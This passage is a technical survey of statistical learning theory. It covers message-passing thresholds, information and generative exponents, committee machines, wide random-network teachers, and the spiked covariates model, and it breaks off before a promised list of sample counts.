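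In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Jean Barbier and colleagues studied this last target with each weight equal to +1 or −1. A search with unlimited computing time could predict it perfectly once n reaches d. The best efficient algorithm they analysed (one whose running time grows no faster than a power of the problem size) does no better than guessing until n = 1.36d, and predicts perfectly only once n reaches about 1.57d. They also trained a neural network with two hidden layers on this target. It learned the rule only approximately, and needed far more examples and iterations than the algorithm.

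### Exact recovery

The algorithm in that comparison is approximate message passing. It repeatedly updates an estimate of each weight, and of that weight's uncertainty, from the prediction errors. In the proportional limit, a short set of equations gives the algorithm's error after every iteration. Researchers widely conjecture that no efficient algorithm does better on problems of this type, so they often treat its thresholds as the limits of efficient learning.

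For phase retrieval without noise, approximate message passing finds β exactly, up to sign, once n is above about 1.13d, although exact recovery is possible in principle from n = d. Maillard, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *Phase retrieval in high dimensions*, calculated the corresponding thresholds on n/d for other kinds of inputs.

| Inputs | Detection by message passing | Exact recovery in principle | Exact recovery by message passing |
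|---|---|---|---|
| Real, Gaussian | 0.5 | 1 | 1.13 |
| Complex, Gaussian | 1 | 2 | 2.03 |
| Real, orthogonal columns | 1.5 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Complex, orthogonal columns | 2 | 2 | 2.27 |

In the rows with orthogonal columns, the input variables are exactly uncorrelated in the training sample, so all eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix are equal. Such data are ideal for linear regression, because the spread of these eigenvalues inflates the error of least squares, but they are the worst case for phase retrieval. Detecting β takes three times as many examples as with real Gaussian inputs, and message passing cannot detect it between n = d and n = 1.5d, even though the data determine it exactly in that range.

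The gap between 1 and 1.13 in the first row closes when the noise is exponentially small. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) shows that, in this case, an algorithm from the theory of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, recovers β efficiently from d + 1 examples. The result has little bearing on noisy data or on trained networks, but it shows that the conjecture about message passing is plausible only if there is some noise.

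Losing the signs makes the biggest difference when β is sparse. If only a fraction s of its entries are nonzero, n = s·d examples are enough in principle for exact recovery, the same as for a noiseless linear target. For the linear target, the number of examples that message passing needs also shrinks towards zero as s does, but Barbier and colleagues found that for phase retrieval it needs more than d/2, however sparse β is.

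### Why one pass over the data is slow

Theorists usually simplify stochastic gradient descent by using one new example at each step. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) showed in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* that the number of examples this version needs depends on a single property of the problem, which they named the information exponent.

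The Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian. The information exponent of a single-index target g(z) is the lowest degree l ≥ 1 at which g has a nonzero Hermite component. It is 1 for any target with a nonzero component along z, 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z.

Suppose the student has one hidden unit, whose weight vector w has length one, and let m be the cosine between w and β. At a random start, m is about 1/√d. The expected loss depends on m through a sum of powers, the lowest of which is mˡ, so when m is small the gradient towards β is proportional to m^(l−1). For z³ − 3z, l is 3, so the gradient at the start is proportional to m², or about 1/d, which is tiny when d is large.

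Each example also pushes w in a random direction. With step size η this random push has length about η√d, and rescaling w to length one afterwards reduces m by a fraction of about η²d. The useful push adds about η·m^(l−1). Progress therefore requires η to be smaller than about m^(l−2)/d, and at that step size the number of examples needed to double m is about

d · (1/m²)^(l−2).

From a random start, the first doubling takes d^(l−1) examples when l is 2 or more. If l is 3 or more, each doubling takes fewer examples than the one before, four times fewer when l = 3. This agrees with Ben Arous and colleagues, who found that nearly all the data goes into the initial search and that the descent afterward is fast. When l = 2, every doubling takes about d examples, and going from 1/√d to order one takes about five doublings for d = 1,000. One-pass training on z² therefore needs about d log d examples,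 only modestly more than the best methods, but the data requirement becomes severe from l = 3 on.

A different algorithm can improve on d^(l−1), but there is a limit for methods that use the label y only by multiplying it by functions of x, as gradient descent on squared loss does. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, describe an earlier lower bound for all such methods. For l of 2 or more, these methods need about d^(l/2) examples or exponentially many queries to the data. Some versions of gradient descent reach this bound by smoothing the loss.

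### Transforming the labels

A method that first applies a nonlinear function to the labels can do much better. Take the target y = z³ − 3z, which has no linear or quadratic part. Since y − 2 = (z − 2)(z + 1)², the label is above 2 exactly when z is above 2. By symmetry, it is below −2 exactly when z is below −2. Now replace each label by

T(y) = 1 if y > 2, −1 if y < −2, and 0 otherwise.

The new label equals sign(z) when |z| > 2 and zero everywhere else. It rises with z, so it has a linear part, of size 2φ(2) = 0.108, where φ is the standard Gaussian density. Its variance is 0.0455. The simple estimate β̂ = XᵀT(y)/n, which is the direction of a heavily penalised linear regression on the new labels, therefore finds β. The formula for its alignment that served for the first gradient step gives a squared cosine of

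0.0117 / (0.0117 + 0.0455·d/n),

which is 0.56 at n = 5d and 0.72 at n = 10d. The best prediction from the direction found at n = 5d has an error of about 4.9, against a variance of 6 for the target. Further training can sharpen this rough estimate.

Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. Equivalently, it is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 for which the average of the degree-k Hermite polynomial of z, given the label y, is nonzero for some y. The generative exponent of the target z³ − 3z is 1, because z must be positive when the label is above 2. For z² it stays at 2, because z and −z have the same label, so the average of z given y is always zero and no transformation of the labels creates a linear part.

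The generative exponent k determines how many examples a much wider class of methods needs. Damian and colleagues prove that statistical query algorithms, which learn from averages of arbitrary functions of the inputs and labels, need about d^(k/2) examples. They reach the same bound for a second framework, based on low-degree polynomials of the data, if a standard conjecture about that framework holds. They also give an efficient algorithm that succeeds with that many examples, or with about d if k is 1 or 2. The bounds are strong evidence about efficient learning in general, but not proof, because the lattice method for noiseless phase retrieval lies outside these classes.

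The table gives the number of examples each method needs to predict better than a constant, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The kernel column follows from Ghorbani and colleagues' results on kernels that treat all directions alike.

| Target | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Kernel methods | One-pass gradient descent | Best efficient methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| erf(z) | 1 | 1 | d | d | d |
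| z² | 2 | 2 | d² | d | d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d³ | d² | d |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | d⁴ | d³ | d |

With 1,000 inputs, the target in the third row takes a billion examples to learn with a kernel, a million with one-pass gradient descent, and a few thousand with the transformed regression. In the last row, y is above 3 only when z² is above 6. A large label therefore implies a large |z|, so the spectral method works after a suitable transformation.

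Some targets are hard for every known efficient method. Damian and colleagues construct smooth functions with any generative exponent k. For one with k = 4, they show that about d² examples are necessary and sufficient for methods in these classes, although a search with unlimited computation would succeed with a constant multiple of d examples.

Finding the direction does not always help with prediction either. If y = zξ, where ξ is independent Gaussian noise, a student can find β from the squared labels, and k = 2. But the average label is zero for every input, so even a student that knows β exactly cannot achieve a lower squared error than by always predicting zero.

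*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) introduces a third exponent to distinguish among targets whose generative exponent is 2. When the labels are very noisy, efficient methods can still learn some of these targets, but others develop a large gap between what can be learned at all and what can be learned efficiently.

### Using the same examples twice

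Practitioners rarely transform labels by hand, but training a network on the same examples more than once has a similar effect. This happens in the second step of Moniri and Hassani's experiment with z³ − 3z. The first step adds a multiple of yᵢxᵢ/n to w for each example it uses. Since |xᵢ|² is about d, this shifts w·xᵢ by an amount proportional to yᵢ·d/n. That shift is not small in the proportional limit, so the second gradient depends nonlinearly on yᵢ.

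*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows more generally that using a batch twice lets gradient descent escape the limits set by the information exponent. Reusing batches can even beat one-pass training that uses more examples in total. Symmetric targets such as z² remain an exception, because the weights must first move toward one of two equally good directions, which takes longer. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) finds that the learning rate can also move stochastic gradient descent from the limits set by the information exponent to those set by the generative exponent.

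*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) shows that a two-layer network trained one layer at a time can learn, from about d examples up to logarithmic factors, typical targets that depend on several directions of the input. That is the right rate, but the result does not determine the constant, which decides whether a network beats the linear model in the proportional limit.

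### The constant for trained networks

In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Andrea Montanari and Zihao Wang calculated this constant for phase retrieval with the noiseless target z². Their student has a single hidden unit with the GeLU activation, a smooth function similar to the ReLU. They train it by gradient descent on the full training set, with a loss that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The predicted threshold is n = 6.0d, twelve times the d/2 at which the spectral method starts to work. An activation function that is quadratic near zero lowers the predicted threshold to 3.6d.

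In simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 inputs and 60 runs per setting, the share of runs that found β jumped from nearly zero to nearly one around these values. Starting the GeLU unit from the spectral estimate instead of random weights cut the number of examples it needed by a factor of about five, so the random start accounts for most of the twelvefold gap.

The cause lies in the later phase of training, when progress depends on the curvature of the loss. For z², the unit learns nothing about β before that phase and only fits some of the training labels. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the Hessian, has the form

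(1/n) Σ g(yᵢ, w·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

which is the matrix of the spectral method with g in place of T. The loss and the activation function determine g, and nothing makes it the best choice, so the eigenvector that points towards β appears only at a larger n.

The early fitting raises the threshold in this case. For the GeLU unit, the threshold calculated from the Hessian is about 4.35d at the random start, 5.85d after ten steps and about 6.05d in the limit of many steps. The theorem covers only the Hessian after a fixed number of steps. A heuristic argument and the simulations support the claim that its eigenvector then guides the rest of training.

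Even above the threshold, a network can take many steps to learn β. With 5,000 inputs and a smaller step size, a GeLU unit learned nothing at n = 5d, but it learned β after about 300 steps at n = 10d and after about 100 at n = 15d. Before it learned β, its training error was low and its test error was high, as in grokking. An experimenter who stopped at 200 steps would wrongly conclude that n = 10d is too little data for this network to learn anything nonlinear.

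Montanari and Wang also divide the directions of a more complicated target into easy and hard ones. A direction is easy if some function of the label and the other relevant projections has a linear part along it. A suitable network learns the easy directions in a few steps from any fixed multiple of d examples. Hard directions have a symmetry like that of z². If the target depends on two projections, z₁ and z₂, and swapping them does not change it, then z₁ + z₂ is generally an easy direction and z₁ − z₂ is a hard one. Networks with several hidden units produce targets of this type.

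### The committee machine

The committee machine is a small two-layer teacher. Each of its K hidden units outputs the sign of wₗ·x, either +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of their sum. In the early 1990s, physicists including Henry Schwarze and John Hertz used the replica method to calculate how well a student can learn it. Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018) proved the underlying formula in *The committee machine*, up to one technical assumption, and compared the performance of the best possible student with that of message passing.

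When K = 2 and ties are labeled 0, the label is (sign(z₁) + sign(z₂))/2. Its variance is 0.5 and its linear part has variance 1/π ≈ 0.318, so the linear error floor is about 0.182. The linear part points along the sum of the two weight vectors, w₁ + w₂.

Swapping the teacher's two hidden units changes no label, so the examples don't determine which unit is which. With few examples, the best student therefore has the same estimate for both weight vectors and has learned only their sum. To improve further, it has to learn the difference w₁ − w₂. Swapping the units reverses the sign of this difference, so the data determine it only up to sign, as in phase retrieval.

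For teachers with Gaussian weights, Aubin and colleagues find that each of the student's units starts to match one unit of the teacher when n exceeds 2.04d. This is called specialisation, and the test error falls quickly once it begins. Message passing reaches the best possible error for K = 2, and its results on problems with 10,000 inputs closely match the theory.

The detection formula for phase retrieval helps explain why the threshold is this high. If the student had learned the sum exactly, the same formula, applied to the difference, would give a threshold of about 1.4. This is higher than the 0.5 for phase retrieval because each label shows only whether the two units agree. The actual threshold is higher still because at n = 2d the student has learned the sum only roughly.

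When the weights are restricted to +1 and −1, message passing specialises at n = 1.58d and predicts perfectly from n = 1.99d, while a student with unlimited computing time would predict perfectly from n = 1.54d. A network with a single hidden unit has no symmetry to break, so it does not specialise. Aubin and colleagues show that specialisation is also absent when the activation functions are linear.

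### What the linear model achieves before specialisation

*A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier work on two-layer networks as showing that linear regression matches the best possible test accuracy below the specialisation threshold, and that a network can do strictly better above it. This holds for accuracy, the share of correct labels. For squared error there is a small difference, which is clear in a committee with many hidden units.

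When K is large, the sum of the votes is approximately Gaussian. Its correlation with u, the projection of x on the sum of all weight vectors, is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. If a student has learned only u, the remaining variation in the votes acts as noise, and the student's best prediction of the label is sign(u), which is wrong for 21 per cent of inputs. A linear classifier with the right direction makes the same predictions, so it has the same accuracy.

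The linear prediction of the label with the lowest squared error is 0.64u, with an error of 0.595. The best prediction of any kind from u is an S-shaped curve with an error of 0.561, so a student can get slightly below the linear error using one direction. Aubin and colleagues report half the squared error, so 0.561 appears in their paper as a plateau of 0.28. For K = 2 the two errors are 0.182 and 0.167. A network with an error between these two values has learned some nonlinear structure but has not specialised.

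### The gap in wide committees

A committee with many hidden units needs many more examples, since it has Kd weights. In the limit of large K, Aubin and colleagues find that a specialised solution first appears at n = 7.17Kd, but the best student's error stays on the plateau until n = 7.65Kd, where it drops suddenly. With more data, the error falls roughly as 1.25Kd/n, which is about 0.06 at 20 examples per weight, compared with 0.28 on the plateau.

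Message passing does not specialise at any fixed ratio of n to Kd, because the unspecialised solution remains stable for it. Its error stays at 0.28 while the best possible error goes towards zero. It can specialise only when n grows at least as fast as K²d. For 100 hidden units and 1,000 inputs, the ideal student specialises at about 765,000 examples. K²d is 10 million, but the constant multiplying it in message passing's requirement is unknown.

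*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* reports a similar gap for teachers that add up many independent hidden units. It attributes the gap to the units the student has not yet learned, which act as noise in the labels while the student tries to learn another unit. This noise is stronger for wider teachers.

If message passing is the best efficient algorithm here, then over a wide range of sample sizes the labels contain enough information to identify every hidden unit, but no efficient method is more accurate than a linear classifier. A network that only matches the linear classifier in that range does as well as any known efficient method, so the Bayes-optimal error is the wrong standard for judging it.

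## Targets that are themselves wide random networks

A student needs on the order of Kd examples to tell apart the K hidden units of a committee machine with input dimension d. If the teacher's width grows in proportion to d, Kd is of order d², but the proportional limit supplies only on the order of d examples. In *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023) calculated the lowest possible test error for such teachers in this limit and found that ridge regression with the right penalty reaches it. No other method, including training a neural network, can therefore do better.

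### The linear part of a wide teacher

Their teacher can have several hidden layers. With one hidden layer it is

f*(x) = (1/√k) Σ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x), a sum over k hidden units.

All weights are independent Gaussian variables, scaled so that each wⱼ has length close to one and each aⱼ has variance one. The inputs are Gaussian, possibly correlated, and the activation function is odd, such as tanh or erf. The input dimension, the width of every layer and the number of examples grow together in fixed ratios.

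With isotropic inputs, the linear part of this teacher has the weight vector (μ₁/√k) Σ aⱼwⱼ, whose squared length is close to μ₁². The nonlinear parts of different units are nearly uncorrelated, so their sum has variance close to ν². For erf units, μ₁² is 0.424 and ν² is 0.040, the same as for the single-index target erf(β·x). The best ridge fit therefore has the same error on both targets, for example 0.152 at n = d.

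For the single-index target without label noise, a better method could reach zero error with d examples, because applying the inverse of erf to each label gives one linear equation for β, and d of these equations determine β exactly. For the wide teacher, no method can do better than the Bayes-optimal error, which is 0.152 at n = d. This error approaches the linear error floor of 0.040 as the ratio of n to d grows, but stays above it at any fixed ratio.

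### Why no method can do better

The Bayes-optimal prediction averages over the posterior, which is the distribution of the teacher's weights given the training data. Its error depends on how strongly the output of a network drawn from the posterior correlates with the teacher's output. Cui and colleagues calculate this correlation in several steps, some of which are conjectures.

Cui and colleagues start from Gaussian equivalence, under which the output of a network with fixed random weights is nearly Gaussian over random inputs. Earlier work had proved this for one hidden layer. For deeper networks, they conjecture it and support the conjecture with simulations.

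Gaussian equivalence needs weights that look random, but the student's weights depend on the data. By Bayes' rule, the teacher's weights are themselves a draw from the posterior, so a student drawn from the posterior has the same statistics and also looks like a typical random network. This holds only for the ideal student, which is given the distribution of the teacher's weights. The argument also covers only one network at a time, and Cui and colleagues conjecture that several draws have jointly Gaussian outputs.

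The last conjecture is that the student does not specialise, meaning that the inner product between any student unit and any teacher unit stays of order 1/√d. This conjecture is based on the results for the committee machine.

The Hermite polynomials show why this leaves only a linear function to learn. The parts of degree l in two networks, with weights (a, w) and (a′, w′), have a correlation proportional to

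(1/k) Σᵢⱼ aᵢa′ⱼ (wᵢ·w′ⱼ)ˡ.

The sum has k² terms. If every inner product is about 1/√d, the total is at most about k/d^(l/2), which vanishes for l ≥ 3 as d grows with k proportional to d. An odd activation function has no degree-two part, so only the linear parts of student and teacher can correlate, and the rest of the teacher's output acts as noise.

The replica method turns this into a formula for the optimal error, which equals the optimal error for a linear target with Gaussian weights of squared length r² and label noise of variance s². Here s² is the linear error floor plus the variance of any real label noise. Ridge regression with the penalty λ = (d/n)·s²/r², found earlier for isotropic inputs, is optimal for that linear target.

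Adding hidden layers changes r² and s², but the formula does not depend on the layers' widths. With tanh(2z) as the activation function and one hidden layer, the linear part has variance 0.532 and the floor is 0.103. A second hidden layer multiplies both by 0.769, the square of its own linear coefficient, and adds 0.073 of new nonlinear variance to the floor. The linear part falls to 0.409 and the floor rises to 0.153, so the share of the variance that no linear function can explain grows from 16 to 27 per cent. A linear fit is still the best possible for the deeper teacher.

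Simulations support the formula. Cui and colleagues sampled the posterior numerically for a teacher with 1,000 inputs, one hidden layer and a shifted ReLU, and the errors agreed well with the prediction. They also trained networks of width 1,500 by gradient descent on tanh(2z) teachers with 500 inputs and hidden layers of width 700. The trained networks' errors did not fall below the predicted optimum.

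Kernel regression also reaches the optimum, but sometimes only with a negative penalty. For the tanh(2z) teacher, the ratio s²/r² is 0.194. A kernel built from infinitely many sign units has a built-in ratio of 0.571, which shrinks the fit too much, so its best explicit penalty is −0.24, which cancels the excess shrinkage. Random features with a finite number of units do worse than ridge regression.

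### From conjecture to theorem

*Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* (Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues, 2025) proves the formula for the optimal error by removing the hidden layers one at a time, starting from the output, until only a linear model remains. Each step replaces a nonlinear layer with a linear one plus Gaussian noise, which changes the information the data carry about the weights by a vanishing amount.

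The theorem requires isotropic Gaussian inputs, Gaussian weights and an odd activation function with bounded first and second derivatives, so it covers tanh and erf but not the ReLU. It also holds slightly beyond the proportional limit. When the layer widths are proportional to d, the difference between the two models vanishes as long as n grows more slowly than d^1.5, which is about 32,000 when d is 1,000.

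Camilli and colleagues point out that the theorem compares two optimal students, one learning from the deep network's labels and the other from the equivalent linear teacher's labels. A separate argument is needed to show that ridge regression reaches the optimum on the deep network's own labels. In 2023, Cui and colleagues cited companion work that had established this in some settings.

### Classification

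When the label is only the sign of the teacher's output, linear methods are slightly worse than optimal. Cui and colleagues compared ridge regression and logistic regression with the Bayes-optimal error rate for a tanh(2z) teacher with two hidden layers. With tuned penalties, logistic regression's error rate was about 0.0001 above the optimum, and ridge regression's was about 0.001 above it. A network with two hidden layers, trained with the Adam optimiser (a common variant of gradient descent), did not beat the optimum.

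The training loss is the more likely cause of the small gap, since neither the squared nor the logistic loss matches the way the equivalent teacher produces its labels. The gap is not a sign of nonlinear structure that the linear methods missed, because researchers had found the same kind of gap for teachers with no hidden layer, where a linear classifier has the right form.

Even near-optimal methods are inaccurate for this teacher. The best direction predicts the wrong sign for 17 per cent of inputs, and every method has a higher error rate than that at any fixed ratio of n to d.

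### When n is of order d²

A teacher with k hidden units has about kd weights, so when k is proportional to d, order d² examples might be enough to determine them. Cui and colleagues tested this on small networks, with 30 inputs, 20 hidden units in the teacher and 30 in the student. They trained the student with Adam on teachers with ReLU and erf(2z) units. Once the number of examples was of order d², the student's error fell to about 0.00001. The error of kernel regression was about a thousand times larger, and that of ridge regression was larger still.

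That gap is the size expected from the polynomial parts of the ReLU. A kernel with order d² examples can learn only the linear and quadratic parts, which leave a variance of about 0.011 unexplained.

### The quadratic teacher

The first exact formula at this scale is for hidden units that square their inputs. Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, observed that such a teacher outputs xᵀSx, where S = (1/k) Σ wⱼwⱼᵀ. The label is linear in S, so the task becomes linear regression with a d × d matrix as the unknown. As in phase retrieval, ridge regression on the raw inputs can do no better than predicting the average.

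Without label noise, the error falls continuously and reaches zero at

n = kd − k²/2 if k is at most d, and n = d²/2 if k is larger.

For 1,000 inputs and 500 hidden units, the formula gives 375,000 examples, fewer than the 500,000 weights. The number is smaller because rotating the hidden units among themselves leaves the output unchanged, which removes k²/2 unknowns. When k is larger than d, only the d²/2 distinct entries of the symmetric matrix S need to be found.

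If k is much smaller than d, the best student does no better than predicting the average until n = kd/2. After that, its error as a fraction of its starting value is 4t(1 − t), where t = n/(kd), and it reaches zero at n = kd. These two values of n are the detection and recovery thresholds of phase retrieval, d/2 and d, multiplied by the number of hidden units, k.

Maillard and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that matches the formula in every case they examined. It combines message passing with a step that cleans up the current estimate of S by keeping its eigenvectors and adjusting its eigenvalues. Of the three main steps in their derivation, one is a theorem and two are conjectures. One of the conjectures is that the products of input coordinates can be replaced by a Gaussian matrix.

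Gradient descent from random starting weights, trained on noiseless labels, ended with about twice the optimal error. Averaging the predictions from many such runs brought the error close to the optimum. Both results would follow if each run ended at a random draw from the posterior, because the teacher is also such a draw, and the average squared distance between two independent draws is twice the average squared distance from one draw to the mean. No one has proved that gradient descent samples in this way.

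*How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (Girardin, Troiani and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to structured data and to students trained with a penalty on the squared weights. The test error follows power laws in the number of examples and the width, with exponents that depend on the eigenvalues of the target.

### General activation functions and specialisation

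A student of a quadratic teacher can recover S but not the individual hidden units, because rotating those units leaves S unchanged. Other activation functions break that symmetry. In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) used the replica method to approximate the optimal error for n = αd² and found two phases.

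At small α, the student learns the linear part of the teacher exactly and gradually learns the quadratic part. The cubic and higher parts act as noise as long as the student's units do not align with the teacher's, as the bound on the correlation suggests. Barbier and colleagues call this phase universal because the error does not depend on how the teacher's first-layer weights are distributed. In their simulations, teachers with weights of ±1 gave the errors that the theory predicts for Gaussian weights.

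At a critical value of α, a second solution, in which the student's units do line up with individual teacher units, becomes the more probable one, and the optimal error drops abruptly. For a ReLU teacher with Gaussian weights, half as many hidden units as inputs, equal second-layer weights and label noise of variance 0.1, this happens at α ≈ 5.54, or about 11 examples per first-layer weight. The high number makes sense because the part of the function that remains to be learned has a variance of only about 0.011, a ninth of the noise variance.

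Odd activation functions have no quadratic part, so the universal phase does not improve on the linear fit. Barbier and colleagues found that the optimal error stays constant until the transition and then drops suddenly. With tanh(2z) units, this constant is the linear error floor of 0.103, apart from label noise. If the theory is right, linear regression remains optimal for these teachers beyond the regime where n is proportional to d, up to a fixed multiple of d².

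The derivation assumes jointly Gaussian outputs, as in the 2023 work, and its predictions agree well with simulations. But most of the simulations that confirm the specialised phase started near the teacher's weights, so they show that the good solution exists and how well it predicts, not that a student starting from random weights would find it.

### Whether training finds the better solution

Results were much worse from a random start. For binary first-layer weights and second-layer weights that take only a few fixed values, Monte Carlo sampling reached the specialised solution only if it started near the teacher. For Gaussian first-layer weights, Adam and another sampling method sometimes approached it, but the training time appeared to grow exponentially with d. For second-layer weights from a continuous distribution, the tests were inconclusive. An extended version of the message-passing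 algorithm for quadratic teachers always ended with the error of the universal phase, even above the transition.

In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to several hidden layers and again found that discrete second-layer weights make specialisation hard to reach. The units with the largest second-layer weights specialise first. In deep teachers, the first hidden layer specialises before the later ones, and deeper teachers need more data. The optimal student also does much better than models with fixed features. In a test with 150 inputs, a random-feature model with about three times as many trained weights as the network had a higher error.

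The most recent evidence comes from *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026), which studies one-pass stochastic gradient descent. The student and teacher have the same width, proportional to d, and all second-layer weights are equal. The paper follows the distribution of the inner products between student and teacher units, since there are too many to track one by one.

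Early in training, these inner products are jointly Gaussian to a good approximation, and two groups of quantities, for the linear and the quadratic part, are enough to describe the loss. The student first learns those parts of the teacher. Specialisation begins only after about

kʳ / (log k)^(r−2)

examples, where r is the lowest degree above two in the activation function. For tanh and erf, r is 3. For the ReLU, which has no cubic part, r is 4. Having learned the linear and quadratic parts reduces the noise in the gradient and speeds up specialisation by a constant factor.

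For 1,000 hidden units with tanh activations, the formula gives about 145 million examples, up to an unknown constant, while the ideal student needs a multiple of a million. So stochastic gradient descent reaches the better solution in a reasonable number of steps, but only with far more data. The exponential training times came from experiments that reused a fixed dataset of order d² examples, so they are compatible with this result. Zhou and colleagues estimate when specialisation begins but do not prove it, and they assume noiseless labels and a learning rate that shrinks as the network grows.

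### Teachers with strong and weak units

The linear model's optimality depends on every hidden unit contributing a small, similar amount to the output. Nguyen and Barbier analyse teachers whose units have very unequal second-layer weights v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ …, with squares that sum to one. They assume that n is much larger than d and that the activation function has no quadratic part. From the viewpoint of one unit, the units that the student has not fully learned act as extra noise. Unit i can be learned only if

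(n/d)·vᵢ² / (Δ + ε) > λ_σ,

where Δ is the variance of the label noise, ε is the current optimal error, and λ_σ is a threshold that depends on the activation function. As n grows, the units cross the threshold one after another, and the error falls in a series of sudden drops.

If all k units are equally strong, vᵢ² is 1/k and the condition requires n to be of order kd, which is again of order d² examples. If the i-th weight is proportional to 1/i, the strongest unit carries about 60 per cent of the squared weight, so by the same rule a fixed multiple of d examples is enough to learn it. A network can then beat the linear model with far fewer examples than it would need if the teacher's units were equally strong.

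When the i-th weight is proportional to i^(−β) with β above 1/2, the number of learnable units grows as (n/d)^(1/(2β)), and the optimal error falls as n^(1/(2β)−1). With β = 1, four times the data doubles the number of learnable units and halves the error. Once all k units are learnable, at about n = k^(2β)d, the error falls as 1/n, so four times the data cuts it to a quarter. The slower rate has the same exponent as the diagonal linear network's rate, and that network also learns the strong parts of its target first.

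Nguyen and Barbier trained students with Adam on a tanh(2z) teacher with 200 inputs, 100 hidden units and β = 1. At 40,000 examples, a student narrower than the teacher outperformed one as wide as the teacher, because the wider student fitted noise with units it could not yet learn. When they set the student's width close to the number of learnable units, its error followed the predicted rates, except that the weakest 5 per cent or so of the units stayed unlearned even with the largest datasets.

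The derivation is heuristic. Monte Carlo sampling tested the predicted errors but not the predicted number of learnable units, because the sampler started with those units already equal to the teacher's. For two hidden layers of width proportional to d, the theory predicts that no student can learn any hidden unit until n is of order d², however unequal the second layer's contributions to the output are.

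### Internal features that change without better predictions

When a linear or kernel model is already optimal, a network's features may still depend on the labels. Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, study this in a network with one hidden layer of N units trained on n examples, with n/N fixed. They draw the weights from a posterior whose temperature T sets how closely the network fits the labels.

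Earlier work had shown that the average prediction of this network is that of a Gaussian process, the model of an infinitely wide network, with its kernel K multiplied by one number Q. The prediction at the training inputs is

QK(QK + T·I)⁻¹y = K(K + (T/Q)·I)⁻¹y,

so the rescaling is only a change of the ridge penalty, from T to T/Q. The value of Q depends on the data, but the kernel keeps its shape, and the network cannot fit any function that the fixed kernel could not.

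Training changes more inside the network. Corti and colleagues measure the distance between the average hidden-layer activations of two classes of images. Training makes any two examples of the same class slightly more similar in each hidden unit, by an amount of order 1/N, which is too small to change the kernel in the limit. But the changes all have the same sign as the product of the two labels, so they add up over the N units and the n² pairs of examples to a finite change in the distance between the classes.

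They calculated the distance for 1,000 images of airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. As the temperature rises, the distance first grows and then shrinks. The peak nearly disappears if the labels are shuffled, and disappears completely in the limit of infinite width. In earlier experiments with gradient descent, the classes similarly moved apart early in training, then closer together while the network fitted the hardest examples.

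The first-layer weights change too. In an infinitely wide network, the weights of one unit stay uncorrelated. Corti and colleagues calculated that with 1,500 images and two examples per hidden unit, the correlations were no longer negligible. The correlations grew almost in proportion to n/N, the number of examples per hidden unit. A researcher who measured the weights or the class separation would correctly conclude that the network had learned features, even though a kernel model with a tuned penalty could have made the same predictions.

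The theory applies only to networks with far more weights than examples, so it does not cover the regime of order d² examples where specialisation occurs. The class distance is also an imperfect measure on real data. For handwritten zeros and ones, the two classes are already so different in the untrained kernel that this difference dominates the distance and hides the effect of training.

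## Inputs with hidden low-dimensional structure

The theorems that reduce kernels and very wide networks to ridge regression assume that inputs spread over all d directions, with variance in each direction that stays bounded as d grows. But *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) cites estimates that the images in MNIST, handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, vary along only about 15 underlying dimensions, and the photographs in CIFAR-10 along about 50. If the labels depend on those few dimensions, even a model with fixed nonlinear features can beat linear regression when n is proportional to d.

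### Spiked covariates and the effective dimension

In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020), Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues proposed the spiked covariates model to explain conflicting evidence. Theorists had found many targets that networks learn and kernels do not, but in several experiments on images, kernels were nearly as accurate as networks. In the model, inputs have variance r² in each of d₀ signal directions and variance 1 in each of the other d − d₀ directions. The target depends only on the signal directions, and the student has no prior information about which directions these are.

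The amount of data a kernel needs depends on the effective dimension,

d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

If n is well above d_eff^ℓ and well below d_eff^(ℓ+1), kernel regression learns only the best polynomial approximation of degree ℓ. This is the same rule as for isotropic inputs, with d_eff in place of d, and it applies to the same rotation-invariant kernels.

The term of degree ℓ in the kernel is proportional to (x·x′/d)^ℓ. This is an inner product of features, each of which is a product of ℓ input variables divided by d^(ℓ/2). A product of ℓ signal variables has a mean square of about r^(2ℓ), so its feature has a mean square of about (r²/d)^ℓ. Ridge regression can estimate a feature's weight once n times this mean square exceeds the kernel's built-in penalty, which does not grow with d, so n must exceed (d/r²)^ℓ. There are also about d₀^ℓ products of ℓ signal variables, and a kernel that weights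 them equally needs at least that many examples to distinguish them.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran experiments with 1,024 input dimensions and 16 signal directions. In that setting, the kernel needs roughly the following numbers of examples, ignoring constant factors.

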